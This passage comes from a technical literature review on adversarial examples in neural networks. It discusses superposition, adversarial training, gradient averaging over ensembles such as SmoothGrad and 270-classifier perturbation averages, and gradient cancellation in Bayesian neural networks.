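Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions, using a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. Superposition increases when features are active more rarely, so they trained 30 models in which each feature was active between 100% and 10% of the time. Models with more superposition were easier to attack, apart from a dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models represented fewer features per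 dimension, and in one comparison, the average overlap between features was about half that in the ordinary model. The robust models also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the way features overlap seems to matter too.

In a real network, the true features are unknown and nobody can adjust the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They applied this method to ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 bounds of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When limited to 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active entries rose from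 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a single-step attack.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the better reconstruction except reduced superposition. Another possibility is that robust networks' activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the features are arranged. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations, but rescaling does not rule out this explanation. They acknowledge that they relied on indirect measures and could not estimate how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

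Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025, made the idea precise enough to predict individual attacks. They trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, after squeezing the input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input into the bottleneck and $w_c$ is the direction from which the network reads class $c$, the best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is

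$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

This perturbation also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to their overlap with $w_k - w_j$. The perturbations PGD found had an average cosine similarity with those given by this formula of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

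The toy networks also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. This rose to 98% when correlations between the inputs forced every network into the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then added bottlenecks to vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. In one example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between classes predicted. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. Overlap between classes therefore explains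 little of how attacks work on a network whose final layer is not compressed. A strong penalty on large weights can compress that layer without a bottleneck. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem supports the claim that it is not necessary. The dictionary in their sparse-coding model has no more patterns than dimensions, and the patterns are all at right angles, so nothing forces features to overlap, yet ordinary training still mixes them. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this mixing to how gradient descent works, whereas superposition results from limited space. If limited space were the whole problem, a wide enough network would be robust after ordinary training, but in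 their model it is not.

### Whether robust networks have fewer features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, published in December 2025, found that it does not. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, calculated each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and defined the layer's effective number of features as

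$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

If 50 entries are equally active, $F$ is 50, and rarely active entries add little. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. On toy models with known features, this measure correlated with the true amount at 0.94.

They applied PGD training at several strengths to small networks that sorted handwritten digits or pictures of clothing into 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes, and to ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10. The effect on the number of features went both ways:

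- With two classes, the number rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten, it fell by up to 60%.
- Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task. Those with 512 units gained features, even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18 at full width, the early layers lost up to half their features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

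Bereska and colleagues infer that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by cutting them if it doesn't. The trends with task difficulty and network width are statistically strong overall, but there are exceptions. Some networks gained features under moderate adversarial training and lost them under stronger training, and some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. The measure depends on how well the autoencoder works, so it is better for comparing networks than for counting features.

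These results may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis. A ResNet-18 distinguishing 1,000 ImageNet classes has much less spare capacity than one distinguishing ten CIFAR-10 classes, so on this view it should lose features. But the two groups used different measures, and neither group applied both measures to both data sets. The finding that adversarial training can either add or remove features also complicates the link between superposition and readability. If robust networks were readable only because they had fewer features to entangle, networks that gained features should not become more readable. Bereska and colleagues point this out but did not measure readability.

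In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connected the toy models with the robust and non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used the same set-up as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The weak features stood in for non-robust ones. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its weights had shrunk almost to zero. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

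The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack's bound was a tenth of the average length of an input, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore overwrite any weak feature completely, and the model lost very little by ignoring it. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The model only had to reconstruct its input, so no feature predicted a label. The experiment shows how discarding non-robust features could reduce superposition, but not that this happens in an image classifier.

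The toy-model result conflicts with the claim that adversarial training only purifies features, since whole features disappear. Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 experiment supports that claim, because most neurons survived with small changes. Neither result is conclusive for real networks, since a toy model with built-in weak features is bound to favour removal, and stopping training early, as in the ResNet-34 experiment, favours survival. Bereska and colleagues propose a better test, in which one autoencoder is trained jointly on an ordinary network and a robust one. The shared dictionary would show which features the robust network had kept, altered or replaced.

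### Simpler representations and smaller circuits

Even if robust networks represent images more simply, their calculations need not be easier to follow. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), Elimadi examined the two questions separately using GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained two copies of the published model on the same further billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and the other adversarially, with ten-step PGD perturbations of the numbers that represent each word. Both copies could still tell which of two people named in a sentence was receiving something, with accuracies of 99.6% and 99.4%.

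The robust copy had simpler representations. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% lower error, and 1,196 dictionary entries were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary copy. The robust copy's activations also varied mostly along fewer directions, according to a separate measure that doesn't use an autoencoder. If the same is true of image classifiers, it could partly explain the better reconstruction that Gorton and Lewis found.

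Elimadi then looked for each copy's circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces its behaviour on the task. Each model has 32,491 connections. The search tried only certain circuit sizes, so the connection counts are approximate.

| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Connections, ordinary copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
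| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy had simpler representations, but its circuit was much smaller than the ordinary copy's only when the circuit had to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. To reproduce 70%, the ordinary copy needed fewer connections, and at 85% the two were equal. The robust copy's advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all six adversarially trained versions and in another pair trained on different text. All of these comparisons used the same language task, and Elimadi did not test any image classifiers.

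## How averaging over many models brings out recognisable features

Averaging combines many networks' input gradients, or the perturbations that attacks build from them, into one mean image for people to look at. Unlike adversarial training, it does not change what the networks learn. The mean is readable if the images being averaged share something recognisable and otherwise differ.

### Signal and noise in an average

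Suppose that at some pixel the gradient of network $m$ is

$$g_m = s + n_m$$

where the signal $s$ is the same for every network and the noise $n_m$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the noise of any two networks. Averaging over $M$ networks leaves $s$ unchanged. The variance of the averaged noise is the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

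$$\frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2}{M^2} = r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{M}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $M$ grows. If the noise in one network's gradient has 100 times the power (the squared size) of the signal, the ratio of noise power to signal power in the average is as follows.

| Networks averaged | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.9 | 14.5 |
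| 270 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Averaging 270 networks brings the noise well below the signal if the noise is independent across networks. If the noise has a correlation of 0.05 between networks, it still has more than five times the signal's power after averaging, and adding more networks hardly helps.

The two-pixel classifier with score $x_1 + 3x_2$ shows how both kinds of noise could arise. Its weight of 3 on the pixel that is always 0 came from its random start. A second network might have started at $-3$, and the mean of the gradients $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ is $(1, 0)$, which robust training would also have produced. But if something in the data or the training method gave every network a weight of 3, the mean would still be $(1, 3)$. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixture is this shared kind of noise. It points the same way whatever the random start, so averaging would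 not remove it, though adversarial training does.

Agreement between networks is therefore a poor guide to how readable their averaged gradients are. In the example with $r = 0.05$, the averaged gradients from two separate groups of 270 networks would have a correlation of 0.94, although five-sixths of what they shared would be noise. With $r = 0$, the correlation would fall to 0.73, but the pictures would be much cleaner.

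Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere, so accuracy doesn't guarantee similar gradients. To measure how far real networks agree, they trained 200 networks on each of two image collections, varying only the random start, and compared the networks' gradients for the same test image. The average correlation was 0.92 for pictures of colon tissue and 0.61 for pictures of clothing. However, the gradients of *different* clothing pictures within one network also had a correlation of 0.61, so the clothing result is weaker evidence of agreement between networks than it appears. Averaging over 5 to 20 networks made the gradients more consistent from one group of networks to the next, but Black and colleagues did not examine whether people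 could interpret them.

### Averaging over noisy copies of one image

SmoothGrad applies the same idea to a single network. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that an ordinary network's gradient can change sharply between images that look identical. They followed the gradient at one pixel of a photograph of a gazelle while moving the whole photograph a tiny distance in a random direction. The network's answer never changed, but the gradient at that pixel swung up and down by a large fraction of the biggest value in the whole gradient. They concluded that the gradient at any one point means less than its average over the neighbourhood, which they estimated from $n$ noisy copies:

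$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The pictures were clearest when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies changed them little. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 random photographs and judged SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient, especially for objects on a uniform background. They had no numerical test. They offered their explanation as a conjecture and acknowledged that the noise might instead sharpen the pictures by affecting some textures more than others.

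Noisy copies and separate networks average away different things. The two-pixel classifier is linear, so its gradient is $(1, 3)$ at every noisy copy and SmoothGrad has no effect on it, whereas a second network with the opposite weight cancels the error completely. In general, if the noise has one part with variance $\sigma_a^2$ that belongs to the network and another with variance $\sigma_b^2$ that changes from copy to copy, and all of it is otherwise independent, then averaging over $m$ networks and $n$ copies leaves

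$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{mn}$$

Extra copies reduce only the second part. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) similarly points out that SmoothGrad's output often looks sharper but inherits the weaknesses of whatever method it averages.

### Perturbations averaged over 270 classifiers

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, combined the two kinds of averaging on a large scale. They suspected that the perturbations that fool ordinary networks already contain recognisable features, but that noise in the gradient hides them. They also suspected that each network learns only some of the useful features, so its perturbation shows only fragments of the object.

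They downloaded 274 ImageNet classifiers with many different designs. They used 270 as source models and set aside four for testing: VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception. They used 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes.

1. Make ten copies of the photograph and add different Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the attack.
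2. Attack each source model separately on each copy, looking for any change that makes it give a wrong answer. This gives 2,700 perturbations.
3. Take their mean, pixel by pixel.

In symbols, with $\delta_i$ the perturbation made against network $i$,

$$\bar{\delta}(x) = \frac{1}{2700}\sum_{i=1}^{270}\,\sum_{j=1}^{10} \delta_i(x+\varepsilon_{ij})$$

Each perturbation is the result of a whole attack, so this is not quite the gradient of an ensemble. Menn and colleagues used three attacks that follow gradients. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is essentially PGD without the random start, and here took 50 small steps within an L-infinity bound of 0.02. The CW attack balances the size of the change against its effect on the class scores. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards what would be the nearest decision boundary if the network were linear. For comparison, they also attacked a single network,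 ResNet-50.

The single-network perturbations looked like noise, while the averaged ones showed the outline of the photograph's subject, such as a shark or a frog. In one example, DenseNet-121 classified a photograph as a tree frog with 87.5% confidence. After Menn and colleagues subtracted the frog-shaped pattern, it classified the image as an African chameleon with 81.0% confidence.

To test whether other people saw the same shapes, researchers divided the 200 averaged BIM perturbations into four sets and showed each set to twelve participants, who labelled each picture from the list of 20 classes. Excluding the best and worst scores in each set, average accuracy was 80.7%, against 5% for guessing. This is much better evidence than a grid of chosen examples. Still, the participants had only 20 classes to tell apart, many with distinctive outlines, such as teapot, lemon and giant panda.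 *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with networks on other kinds of adversarial image fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of answers and similar details. The 80.7% might also fall if the alternatives were harder to tell apart.

Menn and colleagues did not have the resources to show people the single-network perturbations or those from the other attacks, so they gave all of them to VGG-16, restricting it to the same 20 classes. They also tested how well each perturbation worked as an attack by keeping only its signs, setting every pixel's change to $+0.02$ or $-0.02$, and adding the result to the photograph.

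| Attack | VGG-16 names the class, one source | VGG-16 names the class, averaged | Test accuracy under attack, one source | Test accuracy under attack, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5.5% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| CW | 4.5% | 38.0% | 77.0% | 19.7% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

The four test networks averaged 81.8% accuracy on the original photographs and 82.0% after random changes of the same size. The figures under attack leave out ResNet-50 because it was the source of the single-network perturbations. Its own BIM perturbation reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the averaged perturbation reduced it to 13.0%. An attack tailored to one network is therefore more effective against that network, but the averaged perturbation works far better on networks the attacker has never used.

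Averaging over many networks should help an attack transfer whatever the result looks like, so better transfer does not prove that the visible shapes cause the damage. Menn and colleagues therefore used hand-labelled maps of the object's pixels to split the averaged perturbations into the parts inside and outside its outline. The part inside lowered average accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The part outside lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though it covered more of the picture. So most of the harm comes from changes to the object itself. But Menn and colleagues counted everything inside the outline as a recognisable feature, including any noise, so the test does not show that a recognisable pattern causes the harm.

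### Checks on the averaging method

The added noise might explain the shapes, because noisy copies sharpen pictures even for one network. To test this, Menn and colleagues repeated the averaging with one noise-free perturbation from each source model. The shapes were still visible but fainter, as one would expect from averaging 270 perturbations instead of 2,700. The contour test also gave nearly the same result, with accuracies of 32.9% to 39.2% for the object and 65.0% to 69.8% for the background.

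They also compared the three attacks' perturbations for the same photograph, looking only at the object. With one source model, the average cosine similarity between attacks was 0.13–0.31. Averaging over models without added noise raised it to 0.40–0.58, and adding the noisy copies raised it to 0.43–0.64. The signal-and-noise model predicts this increase if the attacks share a signal, but noise common to the networks would have the same effect.

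The shapes also appear with attacks that don't compute gradients. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, and the one-pixel attack (which here changed three pixels at a time) searches similarly. Averages of their perturbations showed the object, though Menn and colleagues could test only 40 photographs with the first attack and 10 with the second.

On MNIST, the 100 source models had the same design and differed only in their random starts, so averaging does not require a variety of designs. The test network identified the digit in 57% of averaged BIM perturbations, compared with 18% of single-network ones. For the CW attack, averaging made little difference (44% compared with 46%), because the single-network perturbations were already clear. On CIFAR-10, with 66 source models, the corresponding figures for BIM were 63% and 9%.

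### A negative of the object

The averaged perturbations show the object in negative, with light and dark reversed. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding a faint negative of a shark to a photograph of a shark reduces the contrast of the features that identify it. To display the perturbations, they reversed the sign and adjusted the brightness and contrast to match typical photographs.

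There is a less interesting explanation for such pictures. In a ReLU network without biases, as Etmann and colleagues showed, each class score $z_i$ equals $\langle x, \nabla z_i\rangle$. Putting this into the formula for the loss gradient gives

$$\langle x, \nabla_x L\rangle = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

The sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it is less than $z_y$ whenever the correct class $y$ scores highest. Any step that follows the loss gradient must then move the image partly towards its own negative, whatever the network has learned. This movement may be too small to see in one network, but averaging over many would make it easier to see. If each network's gradient had a cosine of $-0.02$ with the image and was otherwise independent of the rest, the mean over 270 networks would have a cosine of about $-0.31$. People might then recognise the shark only because the average contains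 a faint copy of the photograph.

The human test cannot rule this out, because the right answer was always the class of the original photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some that researchers use to explain a network's decisions. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, look clean because they partly reconstruct the input. Unlike the plain gradient, their pictures hardly change when the user asks about a different class.

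Several facts count against the idea that the averaged perturbations are only copies. The networks in the experiment were not bias-free, and Etmann and colleagues found that about half of the ImageNet gradients they measured pointed slightly away from their images, so the forced movement towards the negative may be weak in practice. Menn and colleagues also left out the clipping that attacks usually use to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, because it could create a resemblance by accident. With clipping, a white pixel can only get darker, and flipping the sign for display makes it white again. Their averaged perturbations for a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog also showed mainly the face, whereas a plain negative would show the whole picture.

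The attack results are harder to explain as the effect of a faint negative. In a bias-free network, subtracting a faint copy $cx$ of the image multiplies every class score by $1-c$, so the predicted class stays the same and a perfect negative would do no harm. The averaged perturbations cut accuracy from 81.8% to 13.2%, so they must weaken some parts of the image more than others or add something new. This is good evidence that they contain information about what networks use to classify, but not that people recognise that same information. Menn and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise, but a faint negative or an edge map of each photograph would have been a more informative control for both the participants and the test networks.

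### Features of another class

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. Averaged perturbations from such attacks can add features of the chosen class, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. When they used the CW attack to turn a Siamese cat into a tiger, the averaged perturbation made its fur more orange, its stripes stronger and its blue eyes orange. When they turned a hen into a cock, the crest grew larger and redder, and a green patch appeared below the head. These features could not come from a copy of the photograph, so the generation effect is the best answer to the objection about negatives. But it is subtler than the masking effect, and the evidence for it on ImageNet consists of examples.

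Menn and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of similar classes. A hen needs a bigger crest to look like a cock, and most networks will find that change. A car could become a snake in many ways, and each network may find a different one. In that case, the signal-and-noise model has no single $s$ to recover. If the networks split evenly between ten unrelated ways of drawing a snake, each drawing appears in the mean at a tenth of its strength.

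Attackers can avoid this cancellation by building one perturbation against all the networks at once, so that each step takes every network into account. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, did this with up to 64 ordinary classifiers. They perturbed 100 photographs to be classified as "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" or "bird", whatever they showed, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255. Judging by eye, they found that the perturbations looked more and more like the target as they added networks.

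When Liu and colleagues used a standard attack that simply averages the networks' gradients, the average shrank towards zero as they went from 1 network to 30. They suggest that this happens because ordinary networks' gradients point in random directions. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, though. If each gradient is a shared signal plus noise with 100 times the signal's power, and the noise is uncorrelated between networks, averaging over 30 networks reduces the gradient's length from about 10 times that of the signal to about 2. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by switching to an attack that steers towards places where the networks' gradients agree. Yet even the plain averaging attack fooled unseen networks more often as they added source models, so the gradients' directions were not entirely random.

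People respond slightly to perturbations built to work on several networks at once, even when the target class has nothing to do with the photograph. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made two versions of the same picture, pushed towards two classes it didn't show, such as "elephant" and "clock". They then asked participants which version looked more like one of those classes. With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, participants chose the version pushed towards that class 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it suggests that some trace of an unrelated target class survives when one perturbation has to work on all the networks.

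A single network can also yield recognisable perturbations. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a network to classify each picture at several resolutions at once, and combined the predictions of its intermediate layers. Attacks on it produced recognisable images of the target class, though Zhang and colleagues later broke this defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that building a perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions makes it look recognisable by default. The way an attacker constructs a perturbation can therefore affect its appearance as much as the choice of networks does.

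### Averaging compared with adversarial training

Menn and colleagues think adversarial training makes gradients readable for the same two reasons as averaging. To a first approximation, adversarial training penalises the length of the gradient. Noise makes the gradient longer without improving accuracy, so training removes it. The penalty also favours complete features over fragments. If two pixels always have the same value, a linear classifier's score depends only on the sum of their weights, so the weights $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ work equally well. The squared length is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the penalty spreads the weight evenly, and the gradient shows both pixels instead of one.

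The noise argument fits well with Srinivas and colleagues' account, in which robust training removes the parts of the gradient that classification does not need. The completeness argument is less general. Under an L-infinity bound, the penalty falls on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for both pairs, so it does not favour spreading the weights. Yet Aggarwal and colleagues got readable gradients from networks trained with L-infinity bounds. Menn and colleagues did not test either argument on adversarially trained networks.

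They also offer a partial explanation for the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned to recognise real frogs after training on pictures of other things that had been invisibly perturbed and labelled "frog". In their view, the perturbations contained faint but genuine frog features that people could recognise if they were clearer. This contradicts the common description of non-robust features as patterns that mean nothing to people. It is consistent with the formal definition, which requires only that a small change can reverse a feature's link to the label, so even a very faint outline of a frog could qualify.

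The evidence for this reading is indirect. Many of the target classes in that experiment must have been unlike the original picture, and Menn and colleagues could not get conclusive results by averaging for such pairs. The frog features may be present in each perturbation and cancel out when averaged, or they may be absent.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether averaging over several adversarially trained networks makes their gradients more readable. Liu and colleagues used such networks only as targets for their attacks. The nearest evidence comes from Smilkov and colleagues, who found that training a network on noisy images sharpened its gradients, as did averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and that doing both gave the clearest pictures. Kaur and colleagues also combined adversarial training with averaging over noisy copies when they generated images,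 but did not separate the effects. In the signal-and-noise model, the benefit of averaging over robust networks would depend on how much noise adversarial training leaves and how much of that noise differs between networks. Nobody seems to have measured either quantity.

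## Whether averaging over a Bayesian ensemble cancels the gradient

What averaging removes depends on which networks are averaged. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the members' loss gradients should cancel completely in one kind of ensemble, a Bayesian neural network.

### Networks drawn from a posterior

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights instead. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which gives the probability of each set before any training, and updates it on the training data $D$ with Bayes' rule:

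$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is high when a network with weights $w$ gives the training labels high probability. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior $p(w)$ and normalising gives the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. To classify an image, the user draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages the predictions of those networks. A network is more likely to be in this ensemble if it fits the data well and the prior gives its weights high probability.

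Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by running a long simulation and comes closer to the true posterior the longer it runs, but it takes too much computation for large networks. Variational inference takes less computation and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

The two-pixel classifier shows why such an ensemble might cancel errors. The data provide no information about the weight of its unused pixel, so that weight's posterior equals its prior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that this happens in neural networks whenever the input features are linearly dependent. Suppose the prior for the unused weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the useful weight is 1. The average of 100 draws of the unused weight is typically about 0.3 in size. The decision boundary of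 the averaged score is then about 0.96 from the picture $(1, 0)$, compared with 0.32 for a network with an unused weight of 3.

The individual networks are as easy to fool as before. The same paper proposes a different remedy, a prior with low variance in the directions that the data leave undetermined. This makes every network's weights small in those directions, much as a gradient penalty does.

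### The cancellation argument

Carbone and colleagues extend this idea to deep networks and curved data manifolds. Their argument runs as follows.

1. With unlimited data and enough neurons, a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold.
2. The loss therefore doesn't change along the manifold, so any gradient that remains points off it.
3. Suppose one network has the off-manifold gradient $v$ at some image. Add to its output a function that is zero on the manifold but slopes away from it, with the slope chosen to turn $v$ into $-v$. A large enough network can represent the result, so some other set of weights produces it.
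4. The two networks agree on all the data, so they have the same likelihood. If the prior favours neither, they have the same posterior probability.
5. In the average over the posterior, $v$ and $-v$ cancel:

$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x, w) \big\rangle_{p(w \mid D)} = 0$$

The argument requires an uninformative prior, such as a uniform distribution or a very wide Gaussian, and exact draws from the true posterior. It also requires a smooth manifold and fully converged training. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to this limit.

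Step 3 shows that each network has an opposite, but not that the opposites are equally common. The average vanishes only if the weights that give $v$ have the same total probability as those that give $-v$. For this reason, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture.

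Stating the result for the loss is also a problem. A loss that cannot go below zero is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero in every direction, even for a single network. The cancellation argument is more informative about raw outputs such as class scores, which can still change rapidly in directions off the manifold when the loss is zero.

Even if averaging cancelled the gradient completely, the model might not be robust. The theorem applies only to images on the manifold, and PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, which is almost certainly off the manifold. A function that is flat at one image can also fall steeply a short distance away.

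### Ensembles trained on resampled data

The bootstrap produces varied networks with less computation by training each one on a random resample of the training images. Carbone and colleagues expect it to give no protection. Resampling makes the networks differ in how they behave along the manifold, but no resample contains a picture that lies off it. In the two-pixel example, if every network starts with a weight of 3 on the unused pixel, every resample leaves that weight at 3. Different random starts would vary it, so this argument doesn't rule out cancellation in ordinary ensembles.

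As evidence they cite *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in which Bekasov and Murray trained simple classifiers to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. For each method, Bekasov and Murray searched for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability. That probability was 0.999 for a single model, 0.961 for a bootstrap ensemble of 1,000 models and 0.558 for 1,000 models sampled accurately from the posterior. The points that fooled one bootstrap ensemble also fooled a second, which gave the wrong class a probability of 0.957. In the same test with Bayesian ensembles, the second ensemble gave the wrong class a probability of only 0.205.

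The members of a bootstrap ensemble shared their mistakes. But Bekasov and Murray searched for adversarial examples only on the spheres, which are the data manifold, so their experiment does not test whether the bootstrap fails because its members vary too little off the manifold.

### Experiments on digits and clothing

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their HMC networks were about 95% accurate on the digits and 89% on the clothing. As they averaged the loss gradient over more posterior draws, its components shrank, and with 100 draws they were already close to zero. Some of this shrinkage would happen in any ensemble, since averaging reduces independent noise.

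They then attacked 500 images per collection, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 and estimating each gradient from 250 draws. For comparison, they raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1 at random.

| Images and inference method | Accuracy, random changes | Accuracy, single-step attack | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
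| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradient had vanished. The single-step attack also did more damage than PGD in three rows. Both patterns resemble the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, so these figures are poor evidence that adversarial examples were rare.

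Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used searches that do not rely on the loss gradient and found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that gradient attacks had left correctly classified. (Wicker and Laurenti also co-authored the theorem.) An uninformative gradient therefore does not make a model safe. On MNIST, gradient attacks worked better when the posterior was approximated more crudely, which fits the theorem's prediction that gradients become less informative near the true posterior.

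### A proof for flat data

Bortolussi and colleagues filled the gap in the 2020 argument for a special case, in which the network is infinitely wide, the weights have independent Gaussian priors and the data manifold is a flat subspace. A Bayesian network of infinite width is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose average prediction is a weighted sum over the training images:

$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

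The function $K$ measures the similarity of two images. In these networks it depends only on the dot products $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x_i$ and $x_i \cdot x_i$. If an image $x$ in the subspace moves a distance $t$ at right angles to the subspace, the products $x \cdot x_i$ don't change, because every training image $x_i$ lies in the subspace. The product $x \cdot x$ grows by $t^2$, which has zero slope at $t = 0$. The average prediction therefore has no slope in directions off the manifold, for any number of training images.

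The off-manifold gradients cancel only when averaged over the ensemble. They still vary between individual networks, so each network can be vulnerable. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for curved manifolds because, they argue, the training images nearest to $x$ have the most influence on the prediction there.

They tested this on a small regression problem with data along a line in a plane. Averaging removed most of the gradient off the line and kept most of the gradient along it. The output's slope off the line averaged 0.123 in a single, ordinarily trained network with 512 hidden neurons, and between 0.013 and 0.048 in HMC ensembles of the same width, depending on the assumed noise in the data. The slope along the line was 1.53 for the single network and 1.20 to 1.33 for the ensembles.

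They also ran new attacks on image classifiers. On MNIST, under PGD with a bound of 0.1, an HMC network kept 86.4% accuracy, a variational one 50.8% and an ordinary one 33.4%. The HMC network was less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered digits (91.4% against 98.4%).

### An average gradient and the gradient of an average prediction

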